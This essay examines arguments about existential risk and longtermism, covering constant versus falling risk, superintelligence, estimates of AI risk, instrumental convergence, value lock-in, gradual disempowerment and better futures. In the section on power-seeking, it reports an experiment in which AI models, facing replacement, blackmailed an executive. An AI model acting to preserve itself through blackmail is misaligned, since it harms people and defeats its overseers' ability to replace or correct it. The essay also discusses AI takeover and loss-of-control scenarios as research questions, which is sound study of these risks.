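Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, asked what happens if existential risk never falls. He argued that believing the risk is very high usually weakens the case for giving it priority. Many people who want to give it priority also believe that it is very high, and they assume that this belief strengthens their case.

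Let v be the value of each century that humanity survives, and r the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity gets the value of this century only if it survives it, which has probability 1 − r. It gets the value of the next only if it survives both, which has probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 0.2, the future is worth only 4v, or four centuries. If r is 0.001, it is worth 999 centuries.

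Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risks as they were. The probability of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus V for everything after it, and v + v(1 − r)/r = v/r. The value of the cut is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out, so the gain from a given proportional cut doesn't depend on how high the risk is. With a risk of 20 per cent, a 10 per cent cut raises the probability of survival from 0.80 to 0.82, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. With a risk of 2 per cent, the same proportional cut raises the probability by only 0.002, but survival is worth 50 centuries, so the gain is again 0.1v. When the risk is higher, the cut raises the probability of survival by more, but survivors can expect a shorter future.

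Ten years of life for 8 billion people is still an enormous amount of good, 80 billion years of life in total, and any programme that could achieve it would deserve a great deal of money. But with the same population, a programme that cuts the risk by only one part in a trillion is worth less than one year of one person's life, however many billions of years humanity might in principle last.

It may be fairer to compare cuts of equal absolute size, since halving a 20 per cent risk is probably harder than halving a 2 per cent one. This comparison further weakens the pessimist's case for reducing risk, because a cut of one percentage point is worth only 0.05v when the risk starts at 20 per cent, but 0.5v when it starts at 2 per cent.

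Later centuries could also be worth more than this one if more people are alive or their lives are better. *High risk, low reward* includes calculations for a 10 per cent cut in this century's risk when the value of a century rises in proportion to its number, or to the square or cube of that number. The cubic case roughly fits a civilisation spreading through space in all directions.

| Growth in the value of a century | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 2% | Risk of 0.2% |
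|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v |

Growth makes survival more valuable in every column, but it adds the most value where the risk is low. Even permanent protection achieves less than one might expect if humanity remains in great danger. An institution that cut a 20 per cent risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth about 0.56v, while one that cut it by nine tenths would be worth 45v.

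Thorstad (2024) argued in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that errors in such calculations have made leading estimates substantially too high. One common error is to treat a cut in the risk over all future time as a cut in the risk this century. Bostrom's one percentage point is an increase in the chance that humanity survives through the whole long future, and making only the next hundred years safer can't achieve that if every later century is equally dangerous.

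Critics have attacked the assumption of constant risk. One commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of the argument, pointed out that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times more reliable, and that a richer civilisation would spend more on survival. Another observed that humanity could hardly have survived this long if the risk had always been 20 per cent, so it must have risen recently and might fall again. Thorstad replied that the risk would have to fall fast and keep falling for humanity to have any real chance of surviving indefinitely, and that somebody has to explain why it would.

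*Extinction risk and longtermism* makes a different objection, that it seems overconfident to be nearly certain that humanity will, or won't, survive for a billion years. This is a good reply to anyone who treats constant risk as established. Still, the derivation shows how much of the case for priority comes from expecting the risk to fall.

### A time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations might go through a dangerous period in which their power exceeded their wisdom. The time of perils hypothesis is that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period.

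Suppose existential risk is 0.2 this century and 0.001 in every later one. Cutting this century's risk by 10 per cent raises the probability of surviving it by 0.02. Survival secures the value of this century, v, and an expected future worth 999v, so the cut is worth 0.02 × 1,000v = 20v. Under a constant risk of 0.2 per century, the same cut is worth 0.1v, so it is 200 times as valuable in the time-of-perils scenario.

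This result holds only if the danger passes soon. The next table gives the value of the same 10 per cent cut when the risk stays at 20 per cent for different lengths of time. Every row except the first comes from *High risk, low reward*, and the first follows from the same formula.

| Dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 2v | 20v | 200v |
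| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 5 centuries | 0.9v | 8.3v | 82v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares two patients who face a 20 per cent chance of dying each day. The first is in danger for a weekend and has a 64 per cent chance of a long life afterwards, so it makes sense to spend heavily on improving the odds. The second is in danger for a year, has a less than 1 in 10³⁵ chance of surviving, and would do better to enjoy the time that remains.

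The time of perils matters even to people who are unsure of it. If we give a 10 per cent probability to the version in which the cut is worth 20v, and 90 per cent to constant risk, the expected value is 0.1 × 20v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 2.1v, which is 21 times the value under constant risk alone. At a probability of 1 per cent, the expected value is about 0.3v. Thorstad's argument can therefore greatly lower the priority of existential risk without making it unimportant, but the value falls to about 0.1v only for someone who thinks the time of perils is extremely unlikely.

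Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would reduce the risk by becoming wiser. Thorstad finds their accounts too vague, and calculates that if countries united into a single actor, it would have at most about twenty times as much reason to protect humanity as a large country has now. The economic researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. But in his model, consumption creates the danger, while the risks that worry people most come from new technology, including some meant for safety.

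Settling other planets would protect people from an asteroid or a supervolcano, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes at only about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. A few colonists on Mars could probably do little to stop a superintelligence that had taken control of Earth.

### Would superintelligence end the perils?

Superintelligence is the most popular answer to existential risk among people who worry about AI, even though most of them also regard it as the greatest danger. Bostrom expressed both views in 2002. He wanted superintelligence to come early, provided it was safe, because it could advise governments and shorten the period in which people had dangerous nanotechnology but no defence against it. Getting nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer.

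*Charting the precipice* (Bernard 2023) sets out the current version of this idea. Developers build an aligned AI, one whose goals fit human interests. It does not threaten people itself, it stops anyone from deploying a hostile AI, and it helps deal with other risks such as engineered diseases. It then helps civilisation spread beyond Earth, where no single disaster could reach everyone. *High risk, low reward* sets this argument aside in a footnote, on the grounds that it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a serious omission, because readers who worry about existential risk mainly because of AI may have no other reason to believe in a time of perils.

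Bernard divides the case for giving overwhelming weight to existential risk into 18 premises and finds reasons to doubt every one. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each were 75 per cent likely to be true, the case would have a 0.56 per cent chance of being true. At 50 per cent each, the chance would be about 1 in 260,000. He warns against taking these figures literally, since some premises may be unnecessary and others are likely to be true together. For example, an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics would probably also be good at stopping hostile AI.

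The protection might not last. A risk of 0.1 per cent per century means an expected future of about 100,000 years, and the AI would have to stay aligned through every upgrade in that time. If its goals had a 1 per cent chance per century of drifting and causing a catastrophe, the 10 per cent cut would be worth about 2v instead of 20v. An AI might be able to check its successors far more carefully than people can, but nobody has experience of keeping a complex system serving its original purpose for even a thousand years.

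The people who control an AI might also be a danger. Engineers would consider an AI safe if it did exactly what its owners wanted, but its owners could use it to seize power. An AI strong enough to prevent every attack might need to watch everyone all the time, and Bernard asks at what point people would refuse to give up so much freedom. Permanent, oppressive surveillance would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if it prevented extinction.

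In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, because it would make dangerous technologies easier to create. Work on alignment could make matters worse by speeding up progress towards those capabilities. Suppose that a thousand groups can each use an obedient AI to design a lethal virus, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of releasing one. One of them would then release a virus about once a decade, even though every AI had done what its user asked. Defensive technology might keep up, but alignment alone would not ensure that it did.

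These objections make it less likely that superintelligence would bring a long period of safety, but they do not rule it out. They also affect which work is worth doing. If safety after the transition depends on who controls the machines, a technically successful project that hands them to a dictator may be worth very little.

### Estimates of the risk from AI

There are no past cases from which to calculate the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. Published figures come from personal judgement, surveys, forecasting tournaments, or arguments in which the author estimates the probability of each step separately.

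At a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, participants' median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent from all causes and 5 per cent from superintelligent AI. 80,000 Hours gave a range of 1 to 10 per cent in 2017. Torres reports that Yudkowsky puts the probability of annihilation above 95 per cent. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to one version of the question was 5 per cent, but the mean was about three times as high because a minority gave very high figures.

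In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters spent months exchanging arguments about existential risk, but the two groups' estimates remained very different. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions on questions that resolve within a year or two, but nobody has yet tested their skill on questions about the end of the century.

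| Estimate | Method | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, 2017 | Judgement | Severe, even existential, catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 1–10% |
| Ord, 2020 | Judgement | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Six separate steps | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
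| Specialists, 2022 | Tournament | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Survey | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% |
| Yudkowsky | Argument | Annihilation by superintelligence | Above 95% |

The highest of these figures is about 250 times the lowest. Part of the gap exists because the estimates cover different events. A permanent loss of control that left people alive would count in Ord's estimate but not in the tournament's. The dates also differ. All the dated estimates predate AI systems doing much of the work of AI research, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would say in late 2026.

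The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows most clearly how he arrived at his number. He gave a 65 per cent chance that people could build powerful AI systems that plan and pursue goals by 2070. He then estimated the chance of each further step, assuming the earlier ones had happened: 80 per cent that there would be strong incentives to build such systems, 40 per cent that aligned ones would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive, 65 per cent that some systems would seek power over people in damaging ways, 40 per cent that this would grow until all of humanity had lost control, and 95 per cent that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe. The product of all six figures is about 5 per cent. If both of the 40 per cent figures were 80, it would be 21 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10 per cent.

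Multiplying the probabilities of a long chain of steps towards catastrophe tends to produce a low number, since people seldom give any step a probability near 100 per cent. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start instead from the ways in which humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or governments might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might keep it from destroying humanity, or people might reliably detect and switch off dangerous systems. If each of these four has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, the risk is about 6 per cent. If each has a 90 per cent chance of failing, the risk is about 66 per cent. Anyone who thinks one of these ways of surviving is very likely to work will reach a low figure, whatever they think of the others.

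Writers also choose which part of their estimated range to publish. In the discussion of Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter objected to the habit of stating only a lower bound, such as "at least 10 per cent". A lower bound is easier to defend and may be all a funding decision requires, but readers remember it as the author's actual estimate.

The gap between the estimates matters most to people who believe in a time of perils, in which risk is high now but falls later. If risk later falls to 0.1 per cent per century, cutting the danger from AI by a tenth adds about ten centuries of expected survival on Ord's figure and less than half a century on the superforecasters'. If risk instead stays constant, moving from the lower figure to the higher gives no stronger reason to fund the same proportional cut.

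### The argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith's fourth step, that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, usually rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to win at chess would both do better with more computers and money, and neither could succeed if it were switched off. Many writers conclude that advanced systems with all kinds of goals will try to gain power and avoid being shut down.

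Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful for many goals but denies that this is enough to show that AI threatens humanity's existence. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. One would also have to show that many intelligent systems would probably seek power strongly enough to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Very few people want to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing.

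Defenders often reply that AI may not have such scruples. Trainers can reward the wrong thing, or a system can learn a goal that worked in training and fails elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to open chests with keys, but when there were many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these examples involve very simple programs. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

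He also criticises attempts to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best known is *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021) by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified example, a machine can shut down for good or move among nine other states, and it will settle in whichever of the ten has the highest reward. If we assign ten different rewards to the states in every possible order, shutdown has the highest reward in only a tenth of these orderings. In the rest, the machine does better by staying on. The paper proves more generally that, for most ways of rearranging the rewards, it is better to keep more options open.

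Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the machine counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same reasoning implies that most machines would go there and stay. But if an intelligent machine would see that these states are much the same, their number is a poor guide to what it will do, which undermines the original result too. He adds that training does not hand out rewards at random. Most people value helping an old lady across the road and hate the idea of robbing her, and it isn't just luck that these values aren't reversed.

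The criticism of the theorem is convincing, because the theorem describes what would be best for a machine under many possible sets of goals but doesn't show which goals training will produce. Thorstad's case against the informal argument is weaker, for three reasons.

Carlsmith claims that *some* misaligned systems will seek power, whereas Thorstad asks for evidence that a wide range of intelligent systems probably would. If companies deployed 1,000 independently trained systems and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeking power on a catastrophic scale, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 63 per cent. The other systems might stop that one, and systems trained by similar methods are unlikely to be independent, but a small minority could be enough to cause a disaster.

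Sensible answers in conversation are also limited evidence of how a system will act. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 leading models the role of an email assistant in a fictional company. When the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair, the model often tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs, and some models acknowledged in their reasoning that blackmail was wrong. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other options, and blackmailing one man is far from disempowering humanity. But the experiment shows that a model can recognise that an action is wrong and still take it.

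One group can disempower another without wanting to rule the world. People have never set out to control the future of chimpanzees, but chimpanzees now survive largely where people choose to leave them forest. Machines that sought only more land and energy for ordinary projects could leave people in a similar position if the machines were much more capable and gave too little weight to the effects.

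Thorstad's challenge is a good reason to doubt estimates as high as Yudkowsky's, which require nearly every step of the argument to be close to certain. It is much weaker evidence that the risk is below 1 per cent, because a gap in the argument for a danger doesn't show how large the danger is. It also doesn't address catastrophes that could happen without a power-seeking machine. Nielsen thinks that many people dismiss existential risk because they find rogue AI implausible, and so overlook what humans might do with a superintelligence that obeys them.

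## Lasting change without extinction

People who controlled an obedient superintelligence could set the rules for everyone else without killing anybody, perhaps for as long as civilisation lasts. Later generations might then have much worse lives than they could have had, with no way to change course. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could treat this as a reason to prioritise the singularity.

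### Trajectory changes

The concept of a trajectory change, from Beckstead's (2013) doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, covers such cases. The thesis describes the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds, including how rich and happy people are, what technology they have, and how far their science and culture have developed. This can be pictured as a set of graphs over time. A trajectory change is an action's effect on the shape of those graphs, and it matters most when it lasts a very long time.

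Most good deeds have other kinds of benefit. Curing a child's blindness helps the child and her family within a few years. It may also help her country's economy grow slightly sooner, which moves the world faster along the path it was already on. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later, so his work mostly sped things up. By contrast, the particular men who wrote the American constitution could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to amend.

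Preventing extinction is an extreme trajectory change. Beckstead thought smaller trajectory changes might matter as much, but he doubted that people could aim at specific ones because long-term effects are so hard to predict. Nobody could have predicted those of the life of Jesus, for example. He therefore favoured broad improvements in education, science and political systems. If advanced AI lets people make decisions permanent, there is less reason for this doubt, because people could see in advance which decisions were likely to last.

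### The area under the curve

Ord, in *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, turns the idea into a calculation. Let v(t) be the value that humanity produces per year at time t, and let τ be the number of years it has left. The value of the future is the area under the curve:

V = ∫ v(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = τ.

Suppose humanity has a million years left and produces 1 unit of value a year now, rising steadily to 19 units a year at the end. The average is 10 units a year, so V is 10 million units.

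Ord distinguishes four simple ways to alter the curve. An advancement makes everything happen earlier by a fixed amount of time. A speed-up makes everything happen faster. A gain adds a fixed amount to the value of every year, and an enhancement raises the value of every year by the same percentage. The value of the first two depends on what ends humanity, because faster progress wouldn't change when the Sun burns out but would bring extinction from a dangerous invention closer.

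| Change | Worth if the end date is fixed | Worth if progress brings the end closer |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement of one year | +18 | −1 |
| Speed-up of 1 per cent | +90,000 | −99,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 units a year | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1 per cent | +100,000 | +100,000 |
| Chance of surviving the near future rises from 80 to 81 per cent | +125,000 | +125,000 |

An advancement with a fixed end date replaces one year at today's level with one more year at the final level, so it is worth 19 − 1 = 18 units. If the end comes a year sooner as well, humanity just loses a year at today's level. Better odds of survival work like an enhancement, because they multiply the expected value of the whole future, in this case by 81/80. (The table leaves out the near-term risk itself, which would shrink every row in the same proportion.)

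If a singularity will happen eventually anyway, hastening it by a year is an advancement, worth at most 18 units out of 10 million. Ord estimates that advancing all progress by a year might take about a year's work by everyone alive. The comparison supports Bostrom's view that safety matters much more than speed.

Gains and enhancements are only as valuable as the table suggests if nobody would have brought them about later. This condition is hard to meet. People invented agriculture independently in at least five parts of the world, and if one scientist misses a discovery, another usually makes it. Extinction meets the condition easily, since nobody can reverse it later. Ord thinks an enhancement is most likely to meet it when some feature of civilisation is about to become fixed. If humanity's guiding values will become fixed at some date, an improvement made before then could last as long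 as humanity does.

### How machines could hold goals fixed

Lock-in has been hard to achieve because human institutions drift. The founders of a church or a state die, their successors interpret the founding texts differently, and eventually outsiders or rebels take power. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would remove these obstacles. They conclude that with AGI an institution could probably pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

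First, the institution has to store its goals without decay. A digital record can last indefinitely if a machine keeps several copies and regularly corrects any that differ from the majority. Suppose each bit in a copy has a 1 in a million chance of flipping in a year, and the machine compares the copies annually. With three copies of a record of 10¹⁵ bits, most copies would have the wrong value for about 3,000 bits after the first year. With nine copies, the first such error would take about 8 trillion years on average. These figures assume that errors are independent, so a software fault that damaged every copy at once could still destroy the record.

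Preserving a text perfectly doesn't settle what it means. Americans have preserved every word of their constitution and still argue about what it requires. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose storing minds that understand the goals, along with a description of the goals. These minds could be AI systems or emulations of the founders' brains. When a new kind of case came up, the institution could start a fresh copy of a founder and ask how the goals apply.

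Next, the institution has to act on its goals. Human organisations depend on staff who have their own ambitions and eventually need replacing. An institution run by AI could fill every post with copies of a system whose loyalty it had tested, have them check one another's work, and restart any copy that began to drift from the stored original. It could still learn new facts and change its methods, since only the goals need to stay the same. All of this requires a reliable way to give an AI the intended goals. If developers never find one, they might lock in goals that nobody wanted.

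Finally, the institution might have no rival able to overthrow it. If most of the world's economic and military powers set it up together and gave it the means to defend itself, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think nobody inside civilisation could remove it. Copies in many places would protect it against natural disasters. A single state with a decisive lead in AI might reach the same position without anyone else's agreement.

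They claim that lock-in would be technically feasible, which doesn't show that it is likely. Powers that distrust one another may never agree on what to make permanent, and perhaps none will get far enough ahead to impose its own choice. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson summarizes a similar argument by the philosopher William MacAskill as claiming that such minds, "being immortal, have forever stable values". Immortality alone would poorly support this conclusion, because a mind that keeps learning for a thousand years could come to hold values that its younger self would have hated. The argument depends on the stored originals, the regular checks, and somebody wanting to keep using them.

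Lock-in can also be good. A society might make elections or a ban on slavery permanent. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* lists several things that could become fixed after AGI, including a world government, the legal rights of digital beings, and the division of resources in space. A bad decision about any of these might affect more people than have ever lived.

### The ruler who does not die

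The deaths of dictators have ended or softened many tyrannies. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor denounced his crimes to a party congress. Spain held free elections less than two years after Franco's death. Kurzweil hopes for an end to death, which would remove this limit on dictators.

A dictator's power is limited not only by his mortality but also by his need for people to carry out his orders. In December 1989 the Romanian army stopped defending Nicolae Ceaușescu and joined the crowds, and he was dead within days. Soldiers may switch sides because they have family in the crowds or think the regime is about to fall, but machines that obeyed only the ruler would not.

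A rough calculation shows how the two limits interact. Suppose a new dictator has 30 years to live and a 5 per cent chance each year of losing power if he relies on human soldiers, but only a 0.1 per cent chance if he uses machine soldiers. If we ignore accidents, his expected time in power is as follows.

| | Dies after 30 years | Never ages |
|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers | 16 years | 20 years |
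| Machine soldiers | 30 years | 1,000 years |

A cure for ageing adds only four years to a ruler's expected time in power if his army is human, because somebody would probably overthrow him anyway. Without the cure, machine soldiers add 14 years. Together they multiply his expected rule by more than 60, to about a thousand years, but that is still very short compared with the periods in *AGI and Lock-In*. To last a million years on average, he would have to keep the annual risk of overthrow to about 1 in a million, and no government has come close to that.

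An immortal ruler's values might also change, since over a thousand years he could grow bored, kinder or mad. He could preserve his values more reliably by handing power to an AI designed to pursue them, and he would not need to be immortal to do so. AI that serves a ruler is therefore more dangerous than life extension. Governments that wanted to prevent permanent tyranny would have more reason to control who commands automated armies and police than to hold back research on ageing, which would help billions of people.

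A world without ageing might change more slowly even if it had no tyrants. Some shifts in moral opinion happen because people change their minds, but others happen because the old die and the young think differently. If nobody died, the second process would stop, and a majority that held cruel views could go on outvoting its children. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill's summary of his own paper, lists the first immortal beings among developments that could have extremely persistent effects, though he is not very confident that these developments will occur.

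### Value lost through competition

The future may still go badly if nobody controls it. Bostrom argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that people have too much faith in evolution because it happened to produce creatures like them. Natural selection favours whatever reproduces best in the conditions of the time. Conscious beings who enjoy music and friendship did well in past conditions but might do badly in a world where anyone can copy or redesign minds.

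A population of digital workers might start with equal numbers of two types. One type spends all its time working and copying itself, and its population doubles every month. The other spends a tenth of its time on music and friends, so it grows at nine tenths of the rate. After 100 months, the first population has doubled 100 times and the second 90 times, so the first outnumbers the second by 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1. The music lovers have become a tiny minority although nobody attacked them, and they may be better off individually than they were at the start.

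Bostrom also describes how uploaded minds might save money by handing mental tasks, one after another, to specialised programs that do them better, as people now hand arithmetic to calculators. A mind that outsourced enough of itself might no longer be conscious. If this happened to every mind, the economy could go on producing remarkable things with no one left to enjoy them.

Evolution might not eliminate play, art and humour. If play makes workers more inventive, those who never play will not outcompete those who do. Human art and humour have survived a long history of competition, perhaps because they show other people how clever and healthy the performer is. Bostrom replied that digital minds might demonstrate their abilities with less effort, for example by letting others inspect their code, and that elaborate displays such as art and humour would then lose their purpose.

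The only lasting remedy Bostrom saw was a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level. In the example, a singleton could tax copying just enough to cancel the hard workers' 10 per cent advantage. One country could not do this alone, because untaxed hard workers would multiply elsewhere. Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* suggests that a singleton could take forms other than a conventional world government, such as a friendly superintelligent machine, a single moral code that people enforce on one another, or a set of values that all advanced cultures come to share.

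An authority strong enough to restrain competition everywhere could also keep a bad ruler in power everywhere, leaving its subjects with nowhere to flee and no foreign example of an alternative. Dividing power among rivals protects people against a permanent tyrant but lets the competition continue. A treaty that regulated the copying of minds and little else might avoid the worst of both outcomes, if its inspectors could enforce it without gaining wider powers. States have kept similarly narrow agreements before, though seldom when cheating offered such rapid growth.

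### Gradual disempowerment

Competition could also push people aside without any new species of mind and without anybody intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human interests reasonably well now. This is partly because people influence them deliberately, such as by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also need people to work. A state that lets its population starve loses its taxpayers and soldiers. Nobody had to design this protection, and it is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

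AI would weaken people's influence step by step. Labour now receives about 60 per cent of American national income, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, so most production is by people and for people. A company that lets AI make its decisions may outperform one that insists on human approval, and investors will notice. Young people stop training for work that machines are about to take over, which gives employers even more reason to buy machines. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits needs its citizens' goodwill less. Companies enriched by automation can then fund campaigns against laws that would limit it, so people who lose economic influence lose political influence too.

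Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people are comfortable but have little say in what the economy does. If their income doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of it would fall to a fiftieth of its former size. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because machines outbid them for land and energy. If people's income doubled but the price of land rose tenfold, they could afford only a fifth as much land as before, even though official statistics showed a boom.

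In this account, the process could happen even if no machine sought power and every AI did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems would not be enough. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop it.

Kulveit and colleagues are convincing about the incentives but less convincing that the change would be permanent. For much of the process, people would still own most of the assets, hold all the votes and command the police. They could tax AI or forbid it to own property, and Kulveit and colleagues have to assume that they would not do so until it was too late. International competition makes that failure more likely, since a country that acts alone may fall behind. But people usually notice when they are losing their jobs, and they can vote for governments that would act.

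*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, including this one, and notes that both assume AI progress will continue without interruption while human influence declines. A collapse in wages could cut the demand that pays for new data centres, and political unrest could close some of them. Either would give people another chance to change direction, but it might also bring to power a government willing to lock in its own rule.

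### Surviving and flourishing

If civilisation can survive and still go badly in so many ways, improving the futures in which it survives may be as important as making survival more likely. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, argues that it is. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out the model behind his argument:

expected value of the future = S × F.

S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if that loss does not happen, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future people could feasibly achieve is 1.

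MacAskill's illustrative figures, which he says are close to his own views, are S = 0.8 and F = 0.1. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If people removed all risk to survival and changed nothing else, it would be worth 0.1, an improvement of 0.02. If they left the risk as it was but made every surviving future as good as possible, it would be worth 0.8, an improvement of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Doing both would make it worth 1, an improvement of 0.92, which is 0.18 more than the sum of the two separate improvements.

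A future with an F of 0.1 could still be one that nearly everyone would be delighted to live in. MacAskill thinks that most people imagine utopia as a society like their own, but richer and without its worst faults, and that this might be only slightly better than the present compared with what is possible. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* gives one reason to expect a low F. It treats the value of a future as the product of many factors, such as how people treat digital minds or use resources in space. If there were ten factors and a civilisation scored 80 per cent on every one, its future would be worth 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If it scored 100 per cent on nine factors and 10 per cent on the last, its future would be worth 0.1.

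The ratio depends heavily on F.

| Chance of survival (S) | Value given survival (F) | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from certain survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.44 |

The first three rows are MacAskill's, and the others follow from the same formula. Flourishing is the larger problem whenever F is lower than S.

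A smaller problem can be the better one to work on if progress on it costs less. Funders can't buy perfect survival or a perfect future, so they need to know what a small improvement is worth. With MacAskill's figures, one extra percentage point of survival adds 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and one extra point of flourishing adds 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008. Work on flourishing is therefore the better choice only if a point of it costs less than eight times as much as a point of survival, and nobody knows whether it does. MacAskill regards this as the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

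### Would good values win anyway?

F would be much higher than 0.1 if people tended to discover what is good and act on it. They might do this after a long period of peaceful reflection with the help of superintelligent advisers, and it would be more likely if Kant was right that full rationality brings morality. Suppose there is an even chance that everyone converges on the best values, which makes the future worth 1, and that the future is otherwise worth 0.1. F is then 0.55, and the ratio falls from 36 to about 3.

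MacAskill expects no such convergence by default. He thinks the best futures are a narrow target that people will not necessarily aim at. The earlier arguments support him to some extent. A ruler who locks in his values early leaves nobody free to reflect, and competition among copied minds rewards growth whether or not growth is good. Agreement would not be enough either, since a whole civilisation could agree on something terrible. Still, an even chance of convergence is a plausible guess, and it removes about nine tenths of the difference in scale.

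### Would the effects wash out?

Most attempts to improve the distant future probably have no effect after a few centuries, with preventing extinction the main exception. In Tarsney's model, later events can cancel the benefit of preventing extinction, but many more such events can cancel a change to laws or values, including people simply changing their minds.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* accepts that an answer must identify effects that could have gone another way and that last about as long as extinction does. People must also be able to predict whether those effects are good or bad. MacAskill gives the example of which country, if any, comes to dominate the world this century, which might change the quality of civilisation without affecting how long it survives. Lock-in through AI is the best candidate for effects that last this long. The feasibility argument in *AGI and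 Lock-In* is important here because, without a similar argument, it is hard to see why anything decided this century should matter in a million years.

As a rough test, the factor of eight means that work on survival does more good if improvements in flourishing have less than a 1 in 8 chance of persisting, assuming that a point of each takes the same resources. Someone who gives lock-in a 5 per cent chance and expects all other improvements to fade should favour survival, unless flourishing is much easier to improve. At 50 per cent, they should probably favour flourishing. MacAskill is not confident himself, so his view leaves room for either conclusion.

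### Is there a best attainable future to measure against?

The figure of 0.1 is meaningful only if value can be added and divided. Ord says that his framework assumes value is at least roughly quantitative and each period contributes its own share to the total. The framework doesn't work for someone who cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live, because on that view the value of a year depends on who lives in every other year.

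People who accept putting numbers on the value of a future can disagree enormously about which ones to use, even if they agree on every fact about that future and how likely it is. Suppose civilisation could reach 10¹² stars but settles only 10⁹ of them, and life around each is excellent. If value is proportional to the number of stars, this future is worth 0.001 of the best one. If value rises with the logarithm of the number, it is worth 9/12, or 0.75, of the best. With a survival chance of 0.8, the ratio between the two problems is about 4,000 on the first view and 1.3 on the second.

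*How hard to achieve is eutopia?* calls moral views "easygoing" if they count a wide range of futures as close to the best. Someone with an easygoing view has little reason to prefer work on flourishing. Someone unsure whether an easygoing view is right cannot just average 4,000 and 1.3, because the two scales have no agreed common unit and the average would mostly reflect whichever view produced the larger number. MacAskill points out that his argument does not require objective moral truths, since a sceptic can measure futures by the preferences she would have after ideal reflection. But two sceptics might reach different preferences, and each would then have her own F.

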